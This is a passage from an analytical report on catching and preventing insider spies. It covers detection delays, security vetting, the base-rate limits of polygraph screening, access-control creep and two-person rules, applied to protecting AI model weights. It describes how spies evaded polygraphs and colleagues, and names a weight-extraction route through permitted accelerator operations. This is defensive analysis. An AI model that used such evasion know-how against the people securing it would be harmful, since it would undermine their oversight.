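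Robert Lipka worked at the NSA and spied for the Soviet Union from 1965 to 1974. The FBI arrested him only in 1996, 31 years after he began spying and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence. A spy's career can therefore be much shorter than the time he goes undetected. The first edition of the espionage study, published in 1992, could not have included Lipka's case.

Prosecution policy affects the count too. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute the threefold rise in public espionage cases in the 1980s partly to new laws and a greater willingness to prosecute. In Europe, Estonia accounted for half of the convictions in a Swedish study of the decade to 2021, according to The Geopost's *Out of the shadows Europe exposes its Russian spies*. The researchers attributed this to a determination to expose and convict spies, not to unusually heavy Russian interest in the Baltic states. A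 country with few convictions may have few spies, or it may be poor at finding them or unwilling to take them to court.

European research doesn't yet show how typical the American cases are. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, observed that little was known about how Europe's spies were caught. A newer Swedish study covers 70 cases from 2008 to 2024, but Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex* reports that the most common method was taking photographs, with subjects ranging from parliament buildings to military transports. Many people could take such photographs without a security clearance or insider access.

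### What a company cannot do

In the American figures, government spying on the recipients of leaked secrets exposed about half of the cleared offenders, more than any other method. A private company has no agents in foreign intelligence services, cannot offer a defector a new life, and has no legal power to tap an embassy's telephones. An AI developer that copied the government's rules on clearances and compartments would still be unable to catch insiders this way.

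A government that has those means could warn the developer, but only if the FBI or another agency learned of the theft, connected it to the company and agreed to share what it knew. The agency might hesitate if a warning could endanger its source, as the CIA did in Conrad's case.

Much of the delay in the Montes and Ames cases came after investigators had identified a suspect, while they gathered evidence for a trial. A company that cares more about protecting its secrets than getting a conviction can suspend a suspect's access on weaker evidence. But it first has to suspect the right person, and for that it would depend mostly on reports from colleagues and its own records.

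Publicity would help catch a thief of model weights only if the thief wanted it or the buyer was careless. Trenchant learned of its loss because one of its products had reached an outside broker. A foreign government that obtained model weights could run them on its own computers and never offer them to anyone else. A source in that government might eventually report the theft, but the file that identified Hanssen reached the Americans about two decades after his first sale.

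## Can background checks identify a future spy?

Investigators have often needed years, and a source inside a foreign intelligence service, to catch a spy, so agencies would much rather not hire one. A background check can reveal trouble in a person's past, but it is much less useful against someone who hides his intentions well or has not yet thought of spying.

### What adjudicators look for

Federal agencies use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) to decide who may hold a clearance. The director of national intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets vetting policy. Each of the 13 guidelines describes a concern and lists conduct that may disqualify a person and circumstances that may excuse it.

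| What adjudicators look for | Risk | What may excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, friends, property or business abroad | Divided allegiance, or pressure from a foreign government | Casual contact, or much deeper ties to the United States |
| Heavy debt | Temptation to raise money illegally, poor self-control | Job loss, illness or divorce, if the person then acted responsibly |
| Unexplained wealth | Income from crime, including espionage | A legal source for the money |
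| Illegal drug use | Poor judgment, unwillingness to follow rules | Use long ago, or a record of abstinence |
| Lying, rule-breaking or hidden conduct | Unreliability, pressure from anyone who finds out | A prompt correction before anyone confronts the person |

Foreign ties and debts are fairly directly linked to espionage, since they could give a person a reason to spy or give a foreign intelligence service a way to pressure them. Illegal drug use is less directly linked. Adjudicators treat it mainly as a sign that a person may be careless or ignore rules they dislike, and many people have used drugs without becoming spies.

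The guidelines state that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators. A disloyal applicant who hides it can therefore have the same clean record as a loyal one. The process also relies on applicants for much of the information about them. Adjudicators treat deliberate lies seriously and normally reject anyone who refuses to answer. They can also approve someone despite a concern, with a warning or conditions to manage the risk.

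### How many people agencies clear and refuse

In October 2019, 4.2 million people held clearances, but only 2,949,756 of them had access to classified information, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The number of clearance holders had peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

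Agencies approved 964,138 clearances, including renewals, in fiscal year 2019. Refusals are much harder to count. ODNI calculated how often the intelligence agencies denied or revoked clearances that year, but officials blacked out the percentages before releasing the report.

For fiscal year 2014, the NSA reported that it denied 9.2 percent of clearances, the CIA 6.5 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The CIA also revoked 0.6 percent. The NSA's denial rate was about 90 times the FBI's, probably more because of differences in record-keeping than differences in applicants. ODNI warned that agencies reported denials differently. For example, an agency that rejects doubtful candidates before the clearance stage may record very few denials.

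Even the basic clearance counts are not fully reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked 305 clearance statistics that seven agencies had given ODNI for one quarter of 2024. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 39 percent were inaccurate and another 24 percent were incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. The seven agencies were not a representative sample, but together they report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders.

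### Is 56 percent a failure rate?

Herbig's study of American offenders includes 67 people who began offending in 1990 or later. When they started, 37 held a clearance, 29 did not, and the status of one is unknown. Herbig's rounded figures are 56 percent with a clearance and 43 percent without. The 56 percent is the share of these offenders who held a clearance, so it does not measure how often vetting fails.

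The study's figures don't give a failure rate for background checks, because everyone in the study is an offender. A failure rate would be the share of cleared people who go on to spy. There were 37 known offenders over 26 years, and 4.2 million people had clearances in 2019 alone, which works out to fewer than one in 100,000.

This tiny figure doesn't prove that vetting works, either. It leaves out undiscovered spies, and most people would never spy under any system. To judge vetting, we would need to know how many rejected applicants would have spied if they had been cleared. The record would show 37 cleared spies whether 37 would-be spies applied and vetting stopped none of them, or 370 applied and vetting stopped 333.

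The percentage also depends on how well agencies keep secrets from people without clearances. If those people could never obtain a secret, every spy who stole one would hold a clearance, and the figure would be 100 percent however good the vetting was.

Herbig's list of methods shows that 16 of the 29 uncleared offenders passed only unclassified information, some of it under export controls or other restrictions. Six had lost their access to secrets and relied on their memories or on documents they had kept. Five were accomplices of someone who had, or once had, access. One stole classified material, and another only claimed to have some. Vetting was an earlier chance to stop at least 43 of the 67 offenders, counting the 37 with current clearances and the six former insiders.

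Herbig's figures on motive and recruitment are more useful for judging what investigators look for. Money was a motive for 28 percent of the recent group and divided loyalties for 22 percent. The guidelines on debt and foreign ties are aimed at these two motives, but at most half the group had either one. Disgruntlement and a wish to please someone were the next most common motives, and none of the 13 guidelines is specifically about resentment of an employer.

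Fifty-nine percent of the group volunteered to spy. A check on foreign contacts can miss a volunteer because he may have none until he makes his offer.

### People who turn after they are cleared

The main limit on background checks is that many spies decide to spy only after passing one. Harold James Nicholson worked for the CIA from the 1980s and became a station chief and a valued trainer of young officers. In June 1994, after a bitter and costly divorce, he began selling secrets to Russia, including the names and assignments of every trainee he had worked with. His initial background check could not have revealed this because he had not yet decided to spy.

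Benjamin Bishop was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in Hawaii in 2011. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel who worked as a contractor for the US Pacific Command and held a Top Secret clearance covering compartmented information. They became lovers, and he gave her classified information on nuclear war plans, missile defence and early-warning radar. His lawyer said he did it for love. If so, his motive arose decades into his career, and a background check done before they met could not have found it.

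Half of the recent offenders in Herbig's figures were 40 or older when they began spying, and none was under 20. The figures include people without clearances, but many of the cleared offenders had probably worked with secrets for years before they misused them.

It is harder to excuse a background check that misses an applicant who is already a spy. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers and his wife, Gwendolyn, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. The State Department gave him a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one, and the couple spied for Cuba for about 30 years. By Herbig's account, they had grown marijuana in their basement and travelled illegally to Cuba, apparently before Myers got his clearance, and investigators try to find both kinds of activity.

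In 1985, Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union while officials were still processing his clearance. He had no secrets yet but planned to get some once the clearance came through. Air Force agents learned of the plan through a sting operation.

### Personality, crisis and opportunity

In an article for the CIA's journal, Wilder attributes spying by trusted people to a combination of a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity to spy. She writes that psychologists who study spies consistently find psychopathy, narcissism, immaturity and grandiosity. Healthier people may have some of these traits, but empathy, respect for rules or a habit of thinking ahead restrains those traits.

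A person without these counterweights is more likely to get into serious trouble, which weakens his judgment further. He may fixate on ending the crisis and see a foreign buyer or a website that invites leaks as a way out. Some intelligence services create the crisis themselves, for instance by running up a target's gambling debts or drawing him into a risky affair.

This account fits Nicholson quite well, since he blamed his divorce and found a buyer. But it is much easier to apply after an arrest than before one. Many people go through bitter divorces without selling secrets, and Wilder accepts that some of the traits occur in many, perhaps most, people who never do anything wrong.

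She also allows that a crisis may be invisible to friends and colleagues, as when someone silently nurses a grievance for years. This may well be true, but it makes her account hard to test, because a psychologist who finds no crisis in a spy's life can always suppose that the spy hid it. A real test would measure how often the same traits and crises occur in spies and in cleared people who stayed loyal. Even if the groups differed, a fairly accurate screening test would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are so rare.

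Wilder also limits her article to spies she calls self-serving and excludes those she calls heroic, so her account may not apply to people who act mainly from conviction.

A personal crisis is more helpful for deciding when to check on an employee than for predicting who will become a spy. A bankruptcy, a dismissal or a divorce can happen at any point in a career, and other people often notice. An agency that learns of one in time can talk to the employee, offer help and, if necessary, restrict access for a while.

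### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting is meant to find such trouble sooner than the old reinvestigations did. It is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. Computers repeatedly search records such as criminal cases and credit reports and send an alert when something needs review. The Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of the reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

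The council's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) states that agencies have enrolled the entire national security workforce, which includes everyone with a clearance. By spring 2026, agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the whole vetted workforce, but only 54 percent of people in "public trust" jobs outside national security. The council aims to enrol everyone by September 2028.

The results of these alerts are less clear. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that alerts requiring review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025. These counts don't show how many alerts turned out to be real problems, how many people lost their access, or whether any of them was a spy.

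Based on the 2019 count of cleared people, 100,000 alerts a quarter is roughly one for every 40 people. Nearly all of these alerts must concern matters other than espionage, and someone has to review them. The number of unfinished background investigations at DCSA grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in spring 2026, partly because investigators were following up on alerts.

The reform also depends on a computer system that is years late. The Pentagon expected to finish it in 2019 and now plans to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. By 2024, the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the older ones, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting.

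GAO's survey also found support for the change. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*, continuous vetting had helped reduce risk, save money and improve efficiency. These benefits are plausible, since a continuous check should find an arrest sooner than one done every few years. But a survey of agencies can't show how many insiders the system has stopped.

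Record checks also miss conduct that leaves no record outside the office. Teixeira's supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence he had no reason to read, and a search of credit reports would not have shown that. Such a search probably would not have revealed Bishop's affair either.

### What vetting can do

Vetting works best against a risk already on record. In 1985 Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed secret testimony for Congress and federal agencies. He had lost an earlier job as an FBI clerk, had spent several years in drug rehabilitation and held no clearance. The rules would have kept classified papers from him, but the company, which had lied to government auditors about its security, let him handle them anyway. After about two months in the job, he took a pile of them home and gave the Soviets more than 40 pages.

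The prospect of an investigation may also discourage people with something to hide, although nobody can count how many. It didn't deter John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who worked for North Korea, from trying to get a government job with access to secrets and to place other young Koreans in similar jobs. It does drive away people the government would like to hire. The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting process.

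Clearance holders must report changes in their lives, which also helps an agency act early. If someone conceals a foreign contact, the agency can withdraw his clearance without proving that he is a spy. A private employer, such as an AI company, would have to write any similar duty into its contracts.

The duty is useful only if someone checks what people report. Bishop had to disclose his contacts with foreigners, so he listed his lover under a masculine version of her name. If an official had looked into that entry, he could have lost his access for the lie alone. Bishop kept his access until his arrest in March 2013, almost two years after he met her.

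## Do polygraph tests catch spies?

Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, use polygraph tests as well as background checks. A polygraph records people's bodily reactions as they answer questions. At least two well-known spies passed these tests while spying. Tests set to catch most disloyal people also put many loyal people under suspicion.

### What the instrument records

A polygraph measures heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and sweating. An examiner asks a series of questions and infers from the readings whether the person was telling the truth. The idea is that liars fear being found out and that their fear affects the readings.

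An honest person's anxiety about the test can produce the same reactions as a lie, according to *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. Some evidence also suggests that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. The council expected further work on polygraph technique to bring only modest gains in accuracy, because the readings are ambiguous.

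### Known events and general screening

Investigators sometimes use a polygraph to ask about a known event, with questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Both the examiner and the person being tested know what would count as a truthful answer. A screening test isn't about a known event, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. An employee who once mentioned a project to his wife may not know whether that counts, and may feel he is lying even when his answer is true. The council found that no agency had clear and stable agreement on how to judge answers to screening questions.

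When an agency tests job applicants, it also has to guess from the results what they will do in the future. Even if an examiner correctly concludes that an applicant lied about past drug use, it's unclear how well that predicts whether he will spy.

Research on polygraph accuracy comes almost entirely from tests about known events. The National Research Council relied on 57 studies, most of which used mock crimes, and volunteers in a laboratory have much less to lose than a real spy. Across its laboratory data, the council reported a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index can be read as the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

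That is well above chance. But the council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in real investigations than in the studies, and lower still in screening. Spies may also try to influence their readings, which the council considered a potentially serious threat to the test.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what screening can achieve, the council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of any real polygraph. The agency must still choose a threshold, which is how suspicious a chart has to look before the person fails. The council calculated the results for two thresholds.

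| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 20 |

At the strict threshold, 80 percent of spies fail the test (its sensitivity), as do 16 percent of innocent people (false positives). At the lenient threshold, 20 percent of spies and about 0.4 percent of innocent people fail. With a test of given accuracy, an agency can reduce either missed spies or false positives only by accepting more of the other.

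Most of those who fail are innocent under either threshold because of the base rate, the proportion of spies among the people tested. Here it is 0.1 percent. The strict test catches 80 percent of a group of 10 and wrongly fails 16 percent of a group of 9,990, and the second number is bound to be much larger. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is:

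*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = (0.80 × 0.001) / (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005

The council compared this with a group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. With the same accuracy and thresholds, between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail the test are guilty. The polygraph could therefore be quite useful to a detective, even though most employees who fail it in a security screening are loyal.

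The lenient test gives the right result for more than 99.5 percent of employees, but that figure is a poor measure of how well it catches spies. An agency that passed everyone without testing them would correctly classify 99.9 percent of them without catching any spies.

A somewhat better test wouldn't solve this. Half of the people who fail would be spies only if a test that catches eight spies wrongly failed just eight innocent people, about 200 times fewer than in the example.

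### A laboratory team of 500

Suppose one member of a laboratory's 500-person team is a spy. That base rate, 0.2 percent, is twice the rate in the council's example. If the test performs as it did there, the spy has an 80 percent chance of failing at the strict threshold, but about 80 innocent colleagues fail too, so anyone who fails has roughly a 1 percent chance of being the spy. At the lenient threshold, only about two innocent people fail, but the spy has an 80 percent chance of passing.

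Investigators could realistically look into 80 people, but hardly 1,598. However, 80 people are about a sixth of the team, and suspending them all would badly disrupt the work. Some of them would probably have skills that are hard to replace.

Passing at the lenient threshold is also very weak evidence that someone isn't the spy. It lowers a team member's chance of being the spy from 0.20 percent to about 0.16 percent.

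This calculation assumes that the team has a spy, which favors the polygraph. If only one such team in ten does, a person who fails at the strict threshold has about a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy.

### Which threshold agencies choose

The figures agencies have released suggest they mostly choose lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites a Defense Department report on 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, in which about 3 percent of people reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 of its staff. Its director said fewer than 1 percent still had unresolved results. The council believes most serious spies would pass tests run this way.

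The CIA's experience helps explain why agencies are reluctant to be stricter. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and an official commission said this had "a devastating effect on morale".

The council advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for punishment. Doctors who screen healthy people with an imperfect test can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. Agencies have no such follow-up test for the polygraph, so they have to investigate everyone who fails by ordinary means.

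The Energy Department, whose nuclear laboratories had prompted the review, later narrowed its polygraph programme. It had expected to cover more than 20,000 employees, but reduced that to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007 by requiring a specific cause for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

### What happened when spies took the test

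Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. In May 1986, about a year after his first sale, he reacted when an examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames said that recruiting Soviets was part of his work and that he worried about being approached in Rome, his next posting. The examiner accepted this and passed him. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought the examiner had not resolved the reaction, and they saw signs of deception on questions about disclosing secrets.

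In April 1991 Ames reacted to a question about concealed contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test, and four days later a different examiner passed him. The CIA had not given the first examiner the results of a background investigation that raised questions about Ames's money. The pass made the investigators hunting for a spy less suspicious of him, and they paused their inquiry into him that autumn.

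The charts may therefore have contained a real clue, at least in 1986. But an examiner who tests hundreds of loyal officers learns that most odd reactions have an innocent cause, and Ames had a plausible explanation ready.

Meanwhile, in 1988, the CIA investigated a loyal officer who had access to some of the operations Ames had betrayed, generally had difficulty getting through polygraphs, and seemed to be spending more than the job paid. The extra money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to the betrayed operations.

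Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, also passed a polygraph. Her lawyer said she had taken at least one during her career (Johnson, 2002, *Cuban spy passed polygraph at least once*). The FBI says Cuba had fully recruited her by the time she joined the agency in 1985 (CNN, 2016), so she was already a spy when she took any test there. After her conviction, the government still planned to use polygraphs to check whether she was telling the truth about what she had done.

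Hanssen's case provides less evidence about accuracy because he apparently took no polygraph during his years of spying. The council thought that if he had taken three over 15 years, he would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage. At the lenient threshold in its example, a spy would have about an even chance of passing three tests in a row if the results were independent. The results probably aren't independent, since whatever helps a person pass once may help him again.

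Harold James Nicholson, the CIA officer who sold Russia the names of his trainees, is the usual example of a polygraph success. His results on routine tests reportedly helped expose him, though by then he was already selling secrets. Investigators still needed other evidence, because American courts generally don't admit polygraph results.

These few cases can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered spies have passed or how many would-be spies were deterred by the prospect of a test. A person may also have nothing to hide on the day of the test. Edward Snowden passed his polygraph a few months before he began his mass downloads.

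### Deterrence and admissions

The agencies' best reply is that a polygraph can be useful even if it is poor at detecting lies. People who expect a test may decide not to spy or not to apply, and people who take one may admit things they would otherwise have hidden.

Admissions are the better-documented benefit. In *CIA and the Polygraph*, Sullivan (2017) recalls the head of the CIA's polygraph office telling him in 1968 that the agency rejected 8 percent of the applicants who took a test, and that 92 percent of those rejections came directly from information obtained in the polygraph sessions. This is one official's remark, recalled almost half a century later, but it suggests that the CIA relied heavily on the sessions when rejecting applicants. It doesn't show how many of those rejected would have become spies.

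In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on a 27-year CIA career. O'Neill is wary of the certainty that the tests can convey but accepts that they draw out confessions. When told that their chart contains an anomaly, some applicants admit to minor security lapses, undeclared relationships or drug use from decades earlier, most of which is far from espionage. Agencies have also halted clearances after someone reacted strongly to a question, even when nobody documented any disqualifying conduct.

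An admission during a polygraph can do harm if the agency handles it badly. Edward Lee Howard was preparing for a CIA posting to Moscow in 1983 when he made damaging admissions during a polygraph, and the CIA abruptly dismissed him. He already knew the details of several operations in the Soviet Union. He grew bitter and is believed to have betrayed those operations to the KGB in 1985.

The evidence for deterrence is thinner. Ames said after his arrest that he might not have decided to spy in 1985 if he had known he would face a test the next year. He had reason to present himself as someone who could have been stopped, but his remark is at least direct testimony from a spy. He also said that passing that test in 1986 had given him confidence.

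The council thought some deterrent effect was likely but was struck by how little scientific evidence there was on what produces it. The effect depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. That belief is risky inside a security agency. Officials told the council that people who passed were widely considered "cleared", a view that may lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

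### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has used polygraphs heavily to look for people who talk to journalists. In 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, ordered tests for more than two dozen of his current and former bodyguards and for some other staff, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*. The Department of Homeland Security also tested staff widely. In 2026 a senior Justice Department official reportedly used the threat of polygraphs to seek a confession, giving political appointees 48 hours to admit to a leak or face possible tests.

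In the summer of 2026, investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the Pentagon body that supports the country's top military officers. Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, reported that the questions covered leaks to the press, including information about munitions that ran short during the war with Iran. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* quoted two unnamed sources who said nobody failed the questions about leaking.

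Conditions for this inquiry were better than for ordinary screening because the questions concerned a known leak and few people had access to the information. If one of the 50 was responsible, the base rate was 2 percent, 20 times the rate in the council's example.

The result is still hard to interpret. At the council's strict threshold, about eight out of 50 innocent people should have failed. Nobody did, which suggests that the examiners used a more lenient threshold or settled their doubts through further questioning. A leaker would then have had a good chance of passing. It's also possible that the group contained no leaker.

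The Pentagon is trying to improve polygraph technology through a new $31 million project that includes software to help score the tests and thermal cameras that look for stress, according to budget documents described in Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). In July 2026 a Pentagon official praised AI tools that would look for deception in what people say. In the autumn DCSA, the agency that vets most clearance holders, said its current research did not include large language models or the analysis of voices and facial expressions. It did not say whether the research included other AI models for detecting deceptive speech.

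The July official also said the developers had trained their models mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers. The council had criticised the older research for relying on similar data. Better scoring might reduce errors somewhat, but the low base rate of spies would affect any new instrument too.

### Why a private company usually can't use one

American companies once used lie detectors widely. According to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), 400,000 workers suffered each year after wrongly failing a test. Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which took effect in December 1988. The act generally bars private employers from testing applicants or staff, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008).

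An employer generally may not ask someone to take a polygraph test, and may not punish a person who refuses, according to the official notice reproduced in Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*. The Department of Labor notes that states and union agreements can impose stricter limits.

The act doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments as employers. It also has limited exemptions for some security firms and for companies that make or distribute controlled drugs. Any private employer investigating a specific theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test, if it reasonably suspects that person and follows the act's safeguards. An AI developer therefore couldn't routinely screen the 500 people who work on its models, but it might be able to test a suspect after discovering a theft.

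Another exemption lets the federal government test certain private individuals who do national security work. If an AI company's engineers did such work, a government agency might be able to test them even though their employer could not.

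## Why do need-to-know rules and monitoring fail in practice?

Background checks and polygraphs miss some spies, so an agency also has to limit what trusted people can access and monitor what they do with it. In practice, people's access tends to grow over the years despite the need-to-know rule, and monitoring software is sometimes missing from the systems where it would matter most.

### Why access lists grow

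Somebody has to decide what each person needs. A manager knows roughly what a new employee will do, but not which of several thousand folders and databases the work will involve, so the easiest option is to copy the permissions of a colleague in a similar job.

Selecting exactly the right data can also be more trouble than handing over all of it. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) describes a British tax employee who had to send auditors a couple of thousand sample records in 2007. The employee found it easier to copy the entire database of 25 million people onto discs, which then got lost in the post.

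Even a correct decision about who needs access goes out of date when people change roles. Eric Johnson, a business school researcher whose work Schneier reports, followed a group of 3,000 people that made 1,000 role changes in three months. People who change roles soon ask for the new permissions they need, but they have little reason to ask to have the old ones removed, and Johnson found that organisations almost never removed them. In large formal organisations, he could predict how long employees had worked there from how much access they had. He estimated that 50 to 90 percent of employees in large organisations had more access than they needed.

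Work also crosses the boundaries managers set. An engineer tracing a fault may need another team's records just once, and nobody could have predicted that when setting up the engineer's account.

Managers are also more likely to be blamed for wrongly refusing access than for wrongly granting it. If a manager refuses access that someone needs, the employee complains, a deadline slips, and everyone knows who said no. Granting too much access usually does no harm unless someone abuses it, perhaps years later, when few people remember who approved it. Approving every doubtful request may be sensible for the manager, but it means that hundreds of people can open a file that only a dozen need.

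Sinclair and Smith report in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* that several medical institutions let every clinician who logs in see any patient's data. The institutions found need-to-know too complex to apply and feared that a patient would die because a doctor could not open a record.

Staff often get around strict rules. An oil refinery required a password to enter its control room, but someone had written the password on the door so that anyone could get in during a fire. Another organisation installed sensors that logged people off when they walked away from their computers, and staff defeated them with Styrofoam cups. The security chief of a large American corporation reportedly spent the first part of each day working around policies his own group had introduced. With workarounds like these, many people have access despite the strict rules,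 and the organisation's records no longer show who is reading what.

Most of these stories are anonymous, because people who admit to breaking the rules can get into trouble. The later dissertation *Access Control In and For the Real World* (Sinclair, 2013) is more systematic. It draws on 52 participants at four companies in finance, software and health care, and concludes that access control there was "dysfunctional at best".

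A much larger count, Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, reports that 2.4 million workers held 3.6 billion permissions and that 96 percent of these went unused. Oso sells software for managing permissions, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. An unused permission also isn't always unnecessary, since some people need certain rights only in an emergency. Still, the result supports the same conclusion as Johnson's estimate.

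### Sharing inside the intelligence agencies

In the years after the September 2001 attacks, leaders of intelligence agencies wanted staff to share more, even though these agencies have stronger reasons than most companies to refuse access. An internal NSA note from March 2004, reproduced in The Intercept's *New IPT* (2018), quotes the agency's two most senior leaders as having said, "It is not about the need to know". The note announced a team that would help share raw data and finished intelligence.

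That December, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, called the whole system of classification, clearances and access protection "broken", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2004). The panel thought agencies should accept as much risk as they could tolerate, because withholding information from people who needed it also did harm. The Washington Times (2004) quotes a complaint that the existing system had no "knob" for adjusting the balance between security and operational needs.

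The panel also distinguished "soft access", where a cleared person sees a document once on a secure screen, from "hard access", where the person holds a copy. Limiting most staff to soft access would have made bulk theft much harder for Manning. It would not have stopped Nathan Laatsch, the Defense Intelligence Agency employee who allegedly copied secrets by hand, but few people could copy hundreds of thousands of documents that way.

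### The people who run the machines

Privileged users are the hardest case. When an ordinary employee opens a file, the computer first checks whether that person is on the access list. A system administrator doesn't need to read the files to maintain that computer, but may be able to do so by changing the list, reading the disk directly or restoring a backup somewhere else.

If files are encrypted and someone else holds the keys, an administrator can move, back up and restore them without being able to read them. The files that Snowden copied from colleagues' network drives would then have been of little use to him unless he had also obtained the keys. But whoever manages the keys becomes a new privileged user. A computer also normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and an administrator with enough control over that computer may be able to copy the decrypted data.

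Some newer hardware is meant to close this gap. In March 2026, a task force that includes security staff from AI companies published a draft standard for protecting advanced models against the most capable states. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes that data stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs an AI model. The accelerator would then block the rest of the computer from reading its memory, so controlling the main machine would not be enough to read the weights.

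Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips don't fully meet this requirement. They also describe an attack that current chips cannot prevent, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data. Encrypted memory is of limited help if an insider can get the data out through the chip's permitted outputs.

A sensitive task can also be divided among several people. One employee might prepare a data export and another release it, while a third person, outside their team, keeps the logs. A strict division of duties would probably have kept Peter Williams, the manager who sold his company's exploits, away from the logs and the inquiry into the leak.

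The draft standard requires two authorised people for critical operations on protected models, and two-person integrity for work in the areas that house those models.

### How two people can fail

If one employee in 1,000 is willing to steal and a computer pairs employees at random, only about one pair in a million will consist of two such people. A two-person rule offers less protection than this calculation suggests when a thief can choose or recruit his partner.

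Clyde Conrad, the American sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary, was the custodian of his unit's classified plans. Another sergeant had recruited him with money and flattery, and Conrad was good at recruiting others. According to Camp, he looked for young soldiers who needed money and had already broken Army rules. He first asked them for small favours, such as carrying cash across borders, and only later for secret documents. One of his recruits, Roderick Ramsay, used the same methods to bring in others without Conrad's knowledge. The case did not test a two-person rule, but it shows that a patient spy can find a willing partner.

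A two-person rule can fail even when the second person is loyal. Snowden's co-workers shared their credentials with him, apparently without knowing what he was doing. An engineer who has to approve a hundred requests a day may stop reading them, and a junior employee may hesitate to refuse the boss. Assigning the second person at random from another team would help with some of this, but that person would have to understand the work well enough to notice something wrong.

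A routine exception can defeat almost any control. During the Second World War, guards protected the British embassy in Ankara, where the less important papers stayed. The ambassador kept his most sensitive papers at his residence and took some to his bedroom to read overnight. The rules forbade this, but it was fairly common among heads of mission because it was convenient. The ambassador's valet, Elyesa Bazna, copied a key while his employer was in the bath. Between October 1943 and March 1944, Bazna photographed thousands of documents and sold them to the Germans.

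### The NSA's reforms, three years on

After Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up 40 measures against insiders. WAMC reported that the agency's chief technologist said anyone with privileged access was "not going to do anything alone". In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

The DoD Inspector General checked seven of the measures and visited four sites for its 2016 audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*.

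| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Give system administrators different levels of access according to their tasks | Done |
| Count system administrators and remove rights they did not need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require an extra authentication step from administrators | Partly done, without covering all high-risk users |
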